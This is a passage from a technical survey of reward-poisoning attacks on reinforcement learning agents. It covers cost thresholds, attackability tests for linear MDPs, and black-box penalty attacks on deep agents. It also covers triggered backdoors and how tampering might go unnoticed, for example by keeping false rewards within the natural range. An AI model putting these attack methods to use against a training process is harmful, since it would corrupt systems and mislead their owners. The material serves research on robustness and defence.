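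For a fixed choice of states, a standard solver finds the best rewards. The algorithm picks the states one at a time, adding whichever raises the score most. Devidze and colleagues tested it on a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms, where the only original reward was 10 at the goal. When they placed rewards of 1 and −1 by hand in five states, the agent learned a worse policy. Optimizing the rewards in the same five states fixed this, and rewards in three states that the algorithm chose worked about as well. In a second task, the agent had to pick up a key before going to the goal. The agent learned nothing from the original reward but succeeded with the new ones, which included a large reward for picking up the key.

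These rewards stay the same throughout training. Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), adds a teacher who redesigns them as the learner's policy changes.

### What the teacher may not know

Zhang and colleagues' teacher knows exactly how the learner updates its table, but this knowledge matters less when rewards are unlimited. When the agent moves from A in the two-state MDP, the table entry for that move rises by the learning rate times the reward. If the learning rate is 0.1 instead of 0.5, a reward of 2.2 raises the entry only from 9 to 9.22, and the agent still prefers to stay. A teacher who knows only that the rate is at least 0.1 can report a reward of 11 and succeed in one step at either rate. An attacker who has to keep its changes small can't use a larger reward to make up for not knowing the rate.

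Sometimes the teacher doesn't know what the learner already knows. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) studies a teacher who gets little feedback from a learner that infers rewards. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) gives language models a task that researchers had earlier given to people. In this task, a learner walks down a network of nodes with rewards, knowing only some of the connections. The teacher sees one walk and may reveal one connection. To choose well, the teacher has to infer from the walk which connections the learner doesn't know.

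The teacher may not know where the agent will have to act, either. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. In the two-state MDP, suppose one reward function gives 1 for staying and 0 for moving, and another gives 1 and 0.9. The second is always 0.9 plus a tenth of the first, and the agent never stops acting, so both rank every course of action in the same order, and no demonstration or comparison there can separate them. If the agent instead acts in an environment where each "stay" carries a 20% risk of a breakdown that ends all rewards, always staying is worth about 3.6 under both functions, but always moving is worth 0 under the first and 9 under the second.

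Their algorithm therefore picks a set of environments that rule out different reward functions, and then picks the feedback to give in each. Learners taught this way had much lower regret in new environments than learners given the same amount of feedback spread uniformly. The best kind of feedback depended on how much the teacher could give. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one compares an action with all its alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between trajectories did better, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones.

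## When is a policy impossible or too costly to install?

An attacker who may report any reward can install any policy in an MDP small enough to list in a table. Limits on the size of each change, the total change or the range of rewards make some policies impossible to install.

### A cap on each change

In their work on adaptive attacks, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker change a Q-learner's reward by at most $\Delta$ on each step. The change may depend on anything, including the Q-table, so the rewards need not follow a fixed pattern and the usual proof that Q-learning converges doesn't apply. They therefore compare the victim with two imaginary learners that visit the same states and take the same actions. One always receives the true reward plus $\Delta$, and the other always receives the true reward minus $\Delta$. A Q-learning update gives a higher result when the reward or the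 stored entries are higher, so the victim's table always stays between the other two. Both imaginary learners get consistent rewards, so their tables converge. An extra $\Delta$ on every step adds $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ to a Q-value, so from some point in training on, no entry in the victim's table is further than that from its true value:

$$\max_{s,a}\,\big|Q_t(s,a)-Q^{*}(s,a)\big| \le \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

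The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed.

Let $g(s)$ be the gap between the true Q-values of the best and second-best actions in state $s$, and $g^{\dagger}(s)$ the gap between the best action and the target action. If each Q-value can move by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, the attacker can close a gap of at most twice that. This gives two certificates, which are caps below which an attack is sure to fail:

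$$\Delta_1=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s g(s), \qquad \Delta_2=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\max_s g^{\dagger}(s)$$

Below $\Delta_1$, the agent eventually learns the true best policy despite the attack. Below $\Delta_2$, it may settle on a wrong policy, but it will always reject the target action in at least one state. In the two-state MDP, every gap is 1, so $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ both equal $0.1 \times 1/2 = 0.05$.

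Zhang and colleagues also give a cap above which an attack is sure to succeed. Their attack uses the construction behind Ma and colleagues' upper cost bound. It raises the Q-value of every target action by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$, lowers those of the other actions by the same amount, and derives the rewards from the new table. No reward then shifts by more than $\Delta$, so the attack respects the cap. The target action comes out ahead if $2\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ exceeds the largest gap, which means

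$$\Delta > \Delta_3=\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_s g^{\dagger}(s).$$

In the two-state MDP, $\Delta_3$ is $1.9/2 = 0.95$. If the target specifies one action per state, $\Delta_3$ is always $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times $\Delta_2$. With a discount factor of 0.9, this ratio is 19, which is also the ratio between the offline cost bounds of Ma and colleagues.

A constant attack on the two-state MDP becomes possible once the cap $\Delta$ exceeds 0.5, which lies between these values. Adding the conditions for the two states shows that always moving is best only if the two "move" rewards add up to more than the two "stay" rewards. The true totals are 0 and 2, and the attacker can raise the first by at most $2\Delta$ and lower the second by at most $2\Delta$, so it needs $4\Delta > 2$, or $\Delta > 0.5$.

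The lower certificate is ten times too low here because it allows for an attacker who raises the value of moving and lowers the value of staying on every future step. But staying once and moving once lead to the same future, so later changes affect both equally and only the first reward separates them. The upper threshold is too high because the constructed attack splits its changes unevenly. It shifts each Q-value by 0.5 so that both equal 9.5, which requires a reward of 0.95 for both actions. The attacker therefore raises the reward for "move" by 0.95 and lowers the reward for "stay" by only 0.05, whereas an even split would have needed 0.5 each.

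On the five-state chain, where the agent has to learn to bump into the wall, the thresholds are 0.0069 and 0.132. Zhang and colleagues ran fixed and adaptive attacks with a cap of 0.1, and all succeeded, so the upper threshold isn't tight. However, their runs lasted 100,000 steps, and they kept the victim's learning rate at 0.9 instead of shrinking it as the theorem requires.

For a fixed attack on a learner whose estimates have settled, $\Delta = 0.1$ is slightly too small. Bumping into the wall forever gives at most $\Delta - 0.1$ per step, a discounted return of $10\Delta - 1$. Walking to the goal returns 0.385, or $0.385 - 3.44\Delta$ if the attacker lowers all four rewards on the way as far as it can. Even then, bumping is better only if $\Delta$ exceeds about 0.103. The successes at 0.1 may therefore depend on the agent rarely visiting the wall, which leaves its estimates there out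 of date.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should leave large gaps between good and bad actions. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gaps, but this helps only if the cap on the attacker's changes doesn't grow too.

### The robust region

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, had already found the lower limit for a narrower class of attacks. Their Q-learner minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards, and the attacker always reports the same false cost for the same state and action. Q-learning then converges as usual, to the Q-table $\tilde Q$ of the false costs $\tilde c$. The Bellman update shrinks the distance between any two tables by a factor of $\gamma$, so

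$$\|\tilde Q-Q^{*}\| \le \gamma\,\|\tilde Q-Q^{*}\|+\|\tilde c-c\|, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \|\tilde Q-Q^{*}\| \le \frac{\|\tilde c-c\|}{1-\gamma}.$$

Let $D$ be the distance from the true Q-table to the nearest table that favours the target policy, measured by the largest difference in any entry. An attack fails if it changes every cost by less than $(1-\gamma)D$. Huang and Zhu call the set of false costs within this bound the robust region. In the two-state MDP, $D$ is 0.5, because the attacker can raise "move" from 9 to 9.5 and lower "stay" from 10 to 9.5. The region's radius, $(1-\gamma)D$, is therefore 0.05.

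For a target with one action per state, this radius always equals $\Delta_2$. Zhang and colleagues' result extends the limit to attackers who vary their changes over time.

The region differs for each target policy, so a learner can use it to judge its own safety only if it can guess the attacker's target. The attacker knows its target and can switch to one with a smaller region. Huang and Zhu's later chapter, *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020), describes the region as useful to both attackers and learners.

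Huang and Zhu also consider an attacker who can falsify costs in only some of the states. They give a condition, involving only the transition probabilities and the discount factor, under which such an attacker can install the target policy whatever the true costs are. The two-state MDP meets this condition for an attacker who controls only state A and wants the agent always to move. If "move" in A gives a reward of $m$, always moving is worth $0.9m/0.19$ from B, while staying forever in B is worth 10. Any $m$ above about 2.11 therefore makes the agent leave B to collect the reward in A again. If B also had the "pause" action, which keeps the agent in place for a reward of −1, the attacker could not make the agent pause there instead of staying. Both actions keep the agent in B, so changing rewards in A cannot make pausing better than staying.

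### A fixed range for rewards

Many reward signals have a fixed scale, as star ratings do. An attacker who cannot report less than 0 can lower an action's reward by at most its true value, so in the two-state MDP, an attacker who can change only the rewards of non-target actions achieves only a tie. If the true reward for "move" were 0.1, lowering the reward for "stay" to 0 would work.

Rangi and colleagues give an example in which such an attacker cannot even make the target policy tie for optimal. It has the same layout as the two-state MDP, but moving gives a reward of 1 from either state, while staying gives 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B. Episodes last two steps, and the target policy is always to stay. From A, the target policy earns $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. An agent that moves to B and stays there earns at least 0.6, because the attacker can report 0 for the move but does not change the reward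 for staying in B.

Changing only the agent's actions doesn't work either. If the agent tries to move from A, the attacker can let it move or make it stay. If it is made to stay twice, it earns 0.5, the same as under the target policy. An attacker who can change both actions and rewards makes the agent stay and reports a reward of 0 for that step, so trying to move earns only $0 + 0.25$. This is the combined attack whose total manipulation grows as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes.

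Rangi and colleagues prove the impossibility only for attackers who never interfere with the target's own actions. They impose this restriction to keep the total cost from growing in proportion to training. Without it, an attacker could reduce the moving rewards to 0 and raise "stay" in A from 0.25 to just over 0.3, making two stays in A worth more than 0.6. This would install the policy, but the cost would keep growing with training. If every episode started in A, the raises alone would cost about 100,000 over a million episodes.

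They also show that any method able to attack every good learner needs total tampering of at least about $\sqrt T$. Chen, Du and Jamieson designed a learner whose regret is of order $\sqrt T + C^2$ when the total tampering is $C$. If $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, this learner's average regret still shrinks to zero, so it keeps following nearly optimal policies.

### An exact test for linear MDPs

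Without the restriction on the target's own actions, an attacker might interfere with them occasionally and still keep the total interference small. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study this possibility in linear MDPs, where each state-action pair has a list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ and the reward at step $h$ is $\phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta_h$. The tabular case has one feature for each pair. They call an environment attackable for a target policy if, against any no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of $T$ episodes while the total interference grows more slowly than $T$. Otherwise, they call the environment intrinsically robust.

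Their test looks for false reward weights $\theta^{\dagger}$ that give the target policy the widest possible margin $\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon^{*}=\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^{\dagger}}\ \epsilon \quad\text{such that}\quad
\begin{aligned}
&Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) \ \ge\ Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,a)+\epsilon\\
&\phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))^{\top}\theta^{\dagger}_h \ =\ \phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))^{\top}\theta_h\\
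&\|\theta^{\dagger}_h\|_2 \ \le\ \sqrt d
\end{aligned}$$

The first condition makes the target action better than every other action $a$. The second keeps the target's rewards at their true values, so the attacker changes nothing while the learner follows the target policy. Both apply only at the states the target policy visits. The third limits the size of the false rewards. The attacker doesn't change the transitions, so the Q-values are linear in $\theta^{\dagger}$ and standard software can solve the program. By the theorem, the environment is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^{*}$ is positive.

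Shared features can make a policy impossible to install, however large the false rewards. Suppose a single state has three actions with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). If rewards are linear in these features, the third action's reward is always the average of the other two, so it can never exceed both. For example, if the third action's reward is 0.5 and the attacker lowers the first action's to 0, the second's must be 1. The attacker can at best make all three tie at 0.5.

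Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report a margin of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 for the example by Rangi and colleagues. That figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The limit on $\theta^{\dagger}$ alone would allow a reward below −1 for moving, which would make the margin positive. The second is that episodes can start in B. If they always start in A, the target policy never visits B, so the attacker may lower the rewards there too, which makes staying in A optimal.

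### Both directions of the proof

If $\epsilon^{*}$ is positive, the attacker reports rewards according to $\theta^{\dagger}$ whenever the learner departs from the target policy. The second condition ensures that the true rewards already match $\theta^{\dagger}$ at all other times, so the learner faces a fixed environment in which the target policy is best by a margin of $\epsilon^{*}$. A learner with low regret therefore rarely departs from the target, and the total cost grows more slowly than $T$, as with the fixed online attacks of Rakhsha and colleagues.

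This argument does not account for what a learner might do in states that the target policy never visits. The program assumes that a learner who enters such a state follows the target policy from there, but no condition gives the learner a reason to do so. The attacker can avoid this problem by lowering every reward in those states when rewards are stored in a table, but when they are computed from shared features, this might also change the target policy's own rewards, which the second condition forbids.

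The other direction uses a learner called LSVI-UCB, which fits Q-values to the features by least squares and adds a bonus to actions it is unsure about. Suppose $\epsilon^{*}$ is negative but a cheap attack still makes this learner follow the target in nearly all episodes. The contradiction comes in four steps:

1. The learner takes the target's actions a number of times proportional to $T$ in every state that the target visits.
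2. The total tampering grows more slowly than $T$, so its average effect on these estimates vanishes, and they converge to the true values.
3. Late in training, the learner still chooses the target, so no other action can have a higher estimate, even with its bonus.
4. The learner's fitted weights therefore correspond to false rewards that satisfy all the program's conditions with a margin of at least zero, so $\epsilon^{*}$ can't be negative.

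This proof, unlike the one by Rangi and colleagues, allows the attacker to change the target's rewards, as long as the total change stays small.

### What the theorem rules out

By this definition, an environment is intrinsically robust if at least one no-regret learner resists every low-cost attack. The proof uses a modified version of LSVI-UCB whose regularization, which pulls the fitted weights toward zero, grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that this learner's regret grows at most as $T^{3/4}$, a weaker guarantee than the usual $\sqrt T$.

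Other learners may be easier to attack in the same environment. In the example with three actions, if the attacker reported rewards of 0 for the first two, a learner that ignores the features and keeps a separate average for each action would settle on the third. The attacker would need to change rewards only when the learner tried the first two. The robustness comes as much from the learner's use of the features as from the environment.

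The case $\epsilon^{*}=0$ is weaker still. The full proof covers only negative values, and for zero the argument considers only attacks of the form in the program. The two-state MDP with rewards between 0 and 1 is exactly such a case, and a different kind of attack succeeds there. Suppose the attacker reports 0 for "stay" and a small reward $\eta$ for "move". Each stay now adds $\eta$ to the learner's regret. If the regret over $T$ steps is at most $\sqrt T$, the learner stays at most $\sqrt T/\eta$ times, so the total cost is at most

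$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\eta}+\eta\,T, \qquad\text{which is } 2\,T^{3/4}\text{ for }\eta=T^{-1/4}.$$

For a million steps, ignoring constants in the regret bound, the attacker would report about 0.03 for each move and change rewards by at most about 63,000 in total. This total grows more slowly than $T$, so the two-state MDP is attackable by the definition above, even though the program returns zero.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also present the upper threshold of Zhang and colleagues as a special case of their own result, but the two results concern different questions. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the learner ends up with the target policy, even if the attacker must keep changing the target's own rewards forever. In the two-state MDP, a cap of 0.96 is enough for that, but an attacker who leaves the reward for "move" unchanged must lower the reward for "stay" by more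 than 1.

### The cost when the attacker has to learn

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the environment. For the two-stage black-box attack in the same paper, whose first stage lasts $T_1$ episodes, the full cost over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

$$H T_1+d^{3/2}H^{5/2}|S|\left(\sqrt{T\,T_1}+\frac{T}{\sqrt{T_1}}\right),$$

which gives the $T^{3/4}$ rate when $T_1$ is about $\sqrt T$. The other factors are large. With 20 states, 10 features and 10-step episodes, they multiply to about 200,000. An attacker who changed every reward as much as possible would spend at most $HT$, and the bound falls below that only after more than $10^{17}$ episodes.

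The bound also requires that no action lead out of the set of states the attacker works with, and that both stages achieve a margin of order $1/|S|$. The theorem assumes, without proof, a limit on the learner's regret after the first stage's interference. If either stage fails its check, the algorithm returns "non-attackable", but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that this shows only that their construction didn't work with the available data, so another attack might still succeed.

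### Tests on learned versions of control tasks

Realistic tasks are rarely linear, so the researchers used a method called CTRL, which trains neural networks to find features that make a task approximately linear. They applied it to three simulated control tasks, each with its own target policy. In Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot should run forward, but the target policy runs backward. In MountainCar, the car should climb one hill, but the target policy climbs the opposite one. In Pendulum, the agent should balance a pendulum upright, but the target policy holds it sideways at 90 degrees. They also tested FrozenLake, a grid task small enough to represent in a table.

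CTRL gives different features each time it runs, so the program classed some versions of the same task as attackable and others as robust. For each task, the researchers collected 100 versions of each kind and attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the attacker's cumulative cost levelled off and whether the learner showed the target behaviour. The table gives the share of versions in which the result matched the prediction.

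| Task | Classed attackable: cost levelled off | Classed attackable: target behaviour appeared | Classed robust: cost did not level off | Classed robust: target behaviour did not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

The predictions were right in at least 88% of cases, but both measures are rough. For the first, the researchers fitted a straight line to the cost of the first 500 episodes and checked whether the later cost stayed below it. An attacker whose cost per episode halved after that point and then stayed constant would pass, although its total cost would still grow in proportion to training. For the second, they counted any FrozenLake agent that did not reach the goal as successfully attacked, even if it had just learned badly.

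The "robust" columns are harder to interpret, because they show that the attacks in the experiment failed, and a different attack might have worked. The researchers also obtained the two kinds of version partly by stopping CTRL early and tuning its settings by hand. If the robust versions tended to have poorer features, a learner might have missed the target behaviour because it learned little at all. One task can yield both kinds, so the label describes a learned representation of the task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say the label guarantees nothing about the underlying task, although they conclude from the tests that it accurately predicts the outcome of attacks there.

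A separate experiment measured how errors affect the classification on random linear MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. With noise added to the reward weights, the classification stayed correct at least 98% of the time when $\epsilon^{*}$ was above 0.1 or below −0.1, even at the highest noise level, 0.2. When $\epsilon^{*}$ was closer to zero, accuracy fell from 98% without noise to 60%. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the classification, but even a little noise in the features, which CTRL has to learn, often reversed it.

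## Do the attacks work on deep reinforcement learning agents?

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their theory on approximately linear versions of control tasks. Other researchers have attacked agents on the original tasks, where a neural network replaces the Q-table. The network receives the state, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and outputs either a Q-value for each action or the action itself.

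### What changes when a network replaces the table

The offline attacks compare actions in every state, which is impossible when states are continuous. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) add that some tabular attacks already need at least as much computation as the learner.

Adaptive attacks have a different problem with deep agents, which compute all their Q-values from the same weights. The Fast Adaptive Attack can correct one entry in a Q-table and move on to the next, because updates to other entries don't change it. In a neural network, a false reward in one state also shifts the values in others, including states the attacker has already dealt with. Researchers also understand the popular deep algorithms less well than tabular ones, so an attacker usually has to assume that the deep ones learn efficiently.

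Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, describe further obstacles. The attacker must act before it sees the agent's future experience, which depends on what the agent learns next. It rarely knows how the environment responds, and finding out can cost too much, for example in financial markets. A short-sighted attack can also backfire, because luring the agent into an action with a low immediate reward may lead it to a state where it earns much more. In their experiments, random changes to the data sometimes helped the agent.

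### Three early attacks

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, tried to teach an agent a chosen policy by altering its observations. The victim was a deep Q-network (DQN), which does Q-learning with a neural network and takes the value of the next state from an older copy of that network. The attacker changes a few pixels in the next image so that the older copy ranks the attacker's preferred action highest. The attacker can't see the victim's network, so it trains a replica on the same observations and designs the pixel changes to fool the replica. More than 70% of the altered images that fooled one network also fooled a second one trained on the same experience.

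The researchers tested the attack on the game of Pong, using a target policy from another network trained to lose. The victim's score soon fell below that of an agent that was not attacked, and it kept losing. But the researchers compared only scores, which don't show how often the victim chose the attacker's action or whether it would have played as badly with clean images.

Sun and colleagues attacked policy-gradient learners, which repeatedly collect a batch of experience and use it to adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Their method, VA2C-P, intercepts each batch and may alter its states, actions or rewards, but only by a limited amount and in a limited number of batches. The attacker uses an imitation of the learner to compute one update from the true batch and another from an altered version. It sends the altered version only if the two resulting policies differ more than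 they did for most earlier batches. To install a target policy, it looks for the alteration that brings the learner's next policy closest to the target. The attacker doesn't need to see the learner's policy, but it must know which algorithm the learner uses.

Most of Sun and colleagues' experiments aimed only to lower the agent's reward. They consider this harder than installing a given policy, because the attacker must first find out which policy is bad. In two targeted tests, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart (CartPole) or land a spaceship (LunarLander), and the target policy was always to go right. Their attack, VA2C-P, made both agents choose that action most of the time. Behzadan and Munir's pixel method mostly failed, even with much larger changes. A policy-gradient agent picks its actions at random according to their probabilities, so raising the target action's probability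 to 51% still leaves the agent choosing something else 49% of the time. But "always go right" is an unusually easy policy to teach, since the agent doesn't have to tell one state from another.

Xu, Zeng and Singh aim only to lower the agent's performance, and they list installing a target policy among the things their attacks can't do. One attack picks a random action for each state and penalizes the agent for taking it. In a maze, the penalized action will probably be the only way out at some crossroads. The other attack penalizes every action except a randomly chosen one, so the agent learns to wander. This attack has a target policy, but the researchers measured only how badly the agent performed.

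Neither attack requires knowledge of the learner's algorithm or the environment. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, trained with TD3, normally scored about 3,500. When the attacker penalized forbidden actions on at most 1% of steps, the best policy the robot learned scored 159. The type of change mattered more than the number of altered steps. Under the same 1% limit, changing the reward by a fixed amount at random times left the score at 3,482, and flipping the reward's sign left it at 3,157. Flipping the sign of every reward would make the worst policy look best, but the attacker would have to interfere on every step.

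### A penalty for straying from the target

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) turns the penalty idea into a method for teaching a deep agent a chosen policy. The attacker sees each state, action and reward, but doesn't know the learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics, and has too little memory to learn from past observations.

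The attack needs a distance $d$ between two actions. When the actions form a short list, $d$ is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, $d$ is the Euclidean distance divided by the largest possible distance, so it lies between 0 and 1. The attacker then reports

$$\widehat R(s,a) = R(s,a) - \Delta\, d\big(a,\pi^{\dagger}(s)\big),$$

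where $\Delta$ is the largest penalty. Xu and Singh call this the adaptive target attack, although it is non-adaptive in the sense of Zhang and colleagues, because the penalty never depends on what the learner currently believes. The attacker doesn't have to know the true reward, since it subtracts the penalty from whatever reward arrives. In the two-state MDP with $\Delta = 2$, this is the familiar attack that lowers the reward for "stay" from 1 to −1 and leaves "move" alone.

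With continuous actions, the penalty grows in proportion to the distance from the target action. Suppose a steering command can be anything from −1 to 1, the target is 0 and $\Delta$ is 10. A command of 0.5 gets a penalty of 2.5 and a command of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.5, so the agent can reduce the penalty by moving slightly closer to the target. A fixed penalty for every command outside some radius would give the agent no such guidance.

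The analysis assumes that, in environments that are not too hard, an efficient algorithm chooses actions close to the best ones for most of its training. Formally, with probability at least $1-p$, the average distance between its actions and the best ones over $T$ steps is at most $\delta$, where $p$ and $\delta$ are small. This assumption serves the same purpose as regret bounds for tabular learners.

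Xu and Singh measure an attack by three numbers: the average distance $\epsilon$ between the agent's actions and the target actions during training, the total change $C$ to the rewards, and the largest single change $B$. They call an attack efficient if all three are low. If the target policy is optimal in the poisoned environment and the learner can learn that environment, their attack satisfies

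$$\epsilon \le \delta+p, \qquad B=\Delta, \qquad C \le (\delta+p)\,T\,\Delta.$$

With probability at least $1-p$, the average distance is at most $\delta$. Otherwise it is at most 1, so the expected average distance is at most $\delta+p$. The attacker makes a change of $\Delta$ for each unit of distance. With $\delta = 0.05$, $p = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 5$, the expected average distance is at most 0.06, and the expected average change is at most 0.3 per step.

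They also prove that no attack gives the target policy a wider lead over its closest rival than the adaptive target attack does, among attacks that change the reward for an action by at most $\Delta$ times its distance from the target. These attacks can't change the target's own rewards, so they can widen the lead only by lowering the rewards of other actions, and the adaptive target attack lowers each one as far as the limit allows.

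The attacker still has to choose $\Delta$ without knowing how much is enough. When actions form a list, $\Delta$ must exceed the largest gain available from departing from the target policy once,

$$\Delta > \max_{s,a}\Big[Q^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s,a)-V^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s)\Big],$$

which is 1 in the two-state MDP. Computing this number requires the knowledge that a black-box attacker lacks. In practice it must guess high, which makes the attack easier to notice. Xu and Singh also assume that a learner can master the poisoned environment, and only their experiments support this. The journal version, Xu and Singh (2025), *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds a lower bound on the attack's efficiency.

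### How closely the victims followed the target

Xu and Singh used three kinds of target policy: randomly generated, medium-skill and expert. An attacker might want a skilled policy because it resembles normal behaviour but has some feature the owner wouldn't want. The table gives the average distance between the agent's actions and the target's during training, without and with the attack.

| Task, learner and largest penalty | Random target | Medium target | Expert target |
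|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging a two-part pendulum), double DQN, 5 | 0.68 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN, 5 | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hopper, DDPG, 20 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged robot), SAC, 30 | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.30 |

The attack reduced the distance in every case. In Acrobot, which has three actions, the attacked agent disagreed with a random target on only 2% of steps, whereas two unrelated policies would disagree on about two thirds. The results for Walker2d are weaker than they look, because two continuous actions drawn at random are about 0.4 apart on this scale. An agent at 0.30 or 0.33 is nearer to the target than chance but still far from copying it. These averages include early training, when the agent is still exploring, so the final policy may be closer to the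 target.

Random target policies were the easiest to teach in all four tasks. A randomly generated network may give similar actions in most states, whereas an expert policy has to react to small differences between states.

In further tests on MountainCar (with double dueling DQN) and the running robot HalfCheetah (with TD3), the attack worked well as long as $\Delta$ was large enough. When $\Delta$ was too small, the agent sometimes behaved as if it had not been attacked, presumably because the target policy was no longer optimal. This matches the thresholds that Zhang and colleagues found for tabular learners.

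The researchers also gave the attacker a fixed total budget, and the attack stopped when it ran out. The agent usually kept choosing actions close to the target, because it had learned to avoid the penalized actions and rarely tried them again. A rival attack that also rewards the target action uses some of its budget on every step. In MountainCar, with a maximum reward change of 3 and a total budget equal to 0.3 per training step, that attack runs out of budget after a tenth of the training. The agent then receives true rewards for the target action too, and these conflict with what it has learned.

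On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the adaptive target attack and VA2C-P were about equally effective, but the adaptive target attack ran about 50 times faster. The target policy was again to always take one fixed action.

### Would anyone notice?

The attacks don't change many rewards, but the changes are large. Xu, Zeng and Singh estimate each task's natural scale by taking the difference in total reward between the best and worst policies and dividing it by the length of the longest episode. Against this scale, both groups allowed very large changes to a single reward:

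| Task | Natural scale per step | Largest change, Xu, Zeng and Singh | Largest change, Xu and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Acrobot | 0.8 | 4 | 5 |
| CartPole | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 42 | 50 |
| Hopper | 4 | 25 | 20 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 25 | 30 |

The largest changes are between 3.5 and about 6 times the natural scale. Xu, Zeng and Singh chose changes this large because smaller ones may not affect learning at all. They say they kept the total change in an episode below the difference between the best and worst policies, but the limit they list for MountainCar is 200, twice that difference.

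A simple check would expose some of these attacks immediately. In MountainCar, every step gives a reward of −1, so a reward of −4 can only be an error or an attack. Reward clipping might stop the attack without anyone noticing. Behzadan and Munir note that the original DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. In MountainCar, this would turn −4 back into −1 and remove the added penalty.

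Tampering is harder to spot in the robot tasks because their rewards vary naturally and small departures from the target bring only small penalties. With a maximum penalty of 20, an action 0.05 away from the target is penalized by 1, which is well within Hopper's normal range. The average reward would still reveal the attack. For the expert target in Hopper, the attacker changed rewards by an average of 4.2 per step, while the expert policy earns only about 3.6 per step. The recorded rewards must therefore have averaged around zero or below, even when the robot was hopping well. For Walker2d, the average change was between 3.0 and 9.9, depending on the target. But an owner training on a new task might not know what rewards to expect, and might conclude that the agent was learning badly.

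Attackers can also avoid implausible rewards. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* reports that earlier attacks with hidden triggers relied on rewards far outside the natural range and failed when rewards were limited to that range. Its own attack selects actions in the training data that led to high rewards and replaces them with the attacker's chosen action.

Other attacks leave rewards untouched or serve a different goal. *Execute Order 66* (2022) describes an attack that alters a small fraction of the training observations so that the agent misbehaves only in chosen states. The attack worked in two Atari games. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) targets deep agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Its attack makes bad policies look good and good ones look bad, which lowers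 performance without steering the agent toward a particular policy. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) poison rewards to plant a triggered behaviour in Hopper and Walker2d. Performance falls by less than 5% when the trigger is absent.

### How an attacker could get access

These studies show what an attacker can do after gaining access to the training process, and nearly all took place in simulation. Tay, the real case that Zhang and colleagues cite, is only a loose example of such an attack. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning a reinforcement learner in practice remains difficult because of the computation required and the uncertainty of real environments.

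User feedback is the most accessible route for an attacker. In Sun and colleagues' example of a recommendation system, an attacker might create fake clicks, block real ones or change a teenager's recorded age so that the system recommends unsuitable items. But Xu and Singh's attacker can alter every reward, while an ordinary user supplies only a small share. Suppose an attacker provided 1% of the feedback on "stay" in the two-state MDP and wanted to bring its average reward below 0. If the other 99% of the rewards were all 1, the attacker's would have to average less than −99. This would be impossible in a system that accepts only ratings from 1 to 5, so the attacker would need to control many accounts instead.

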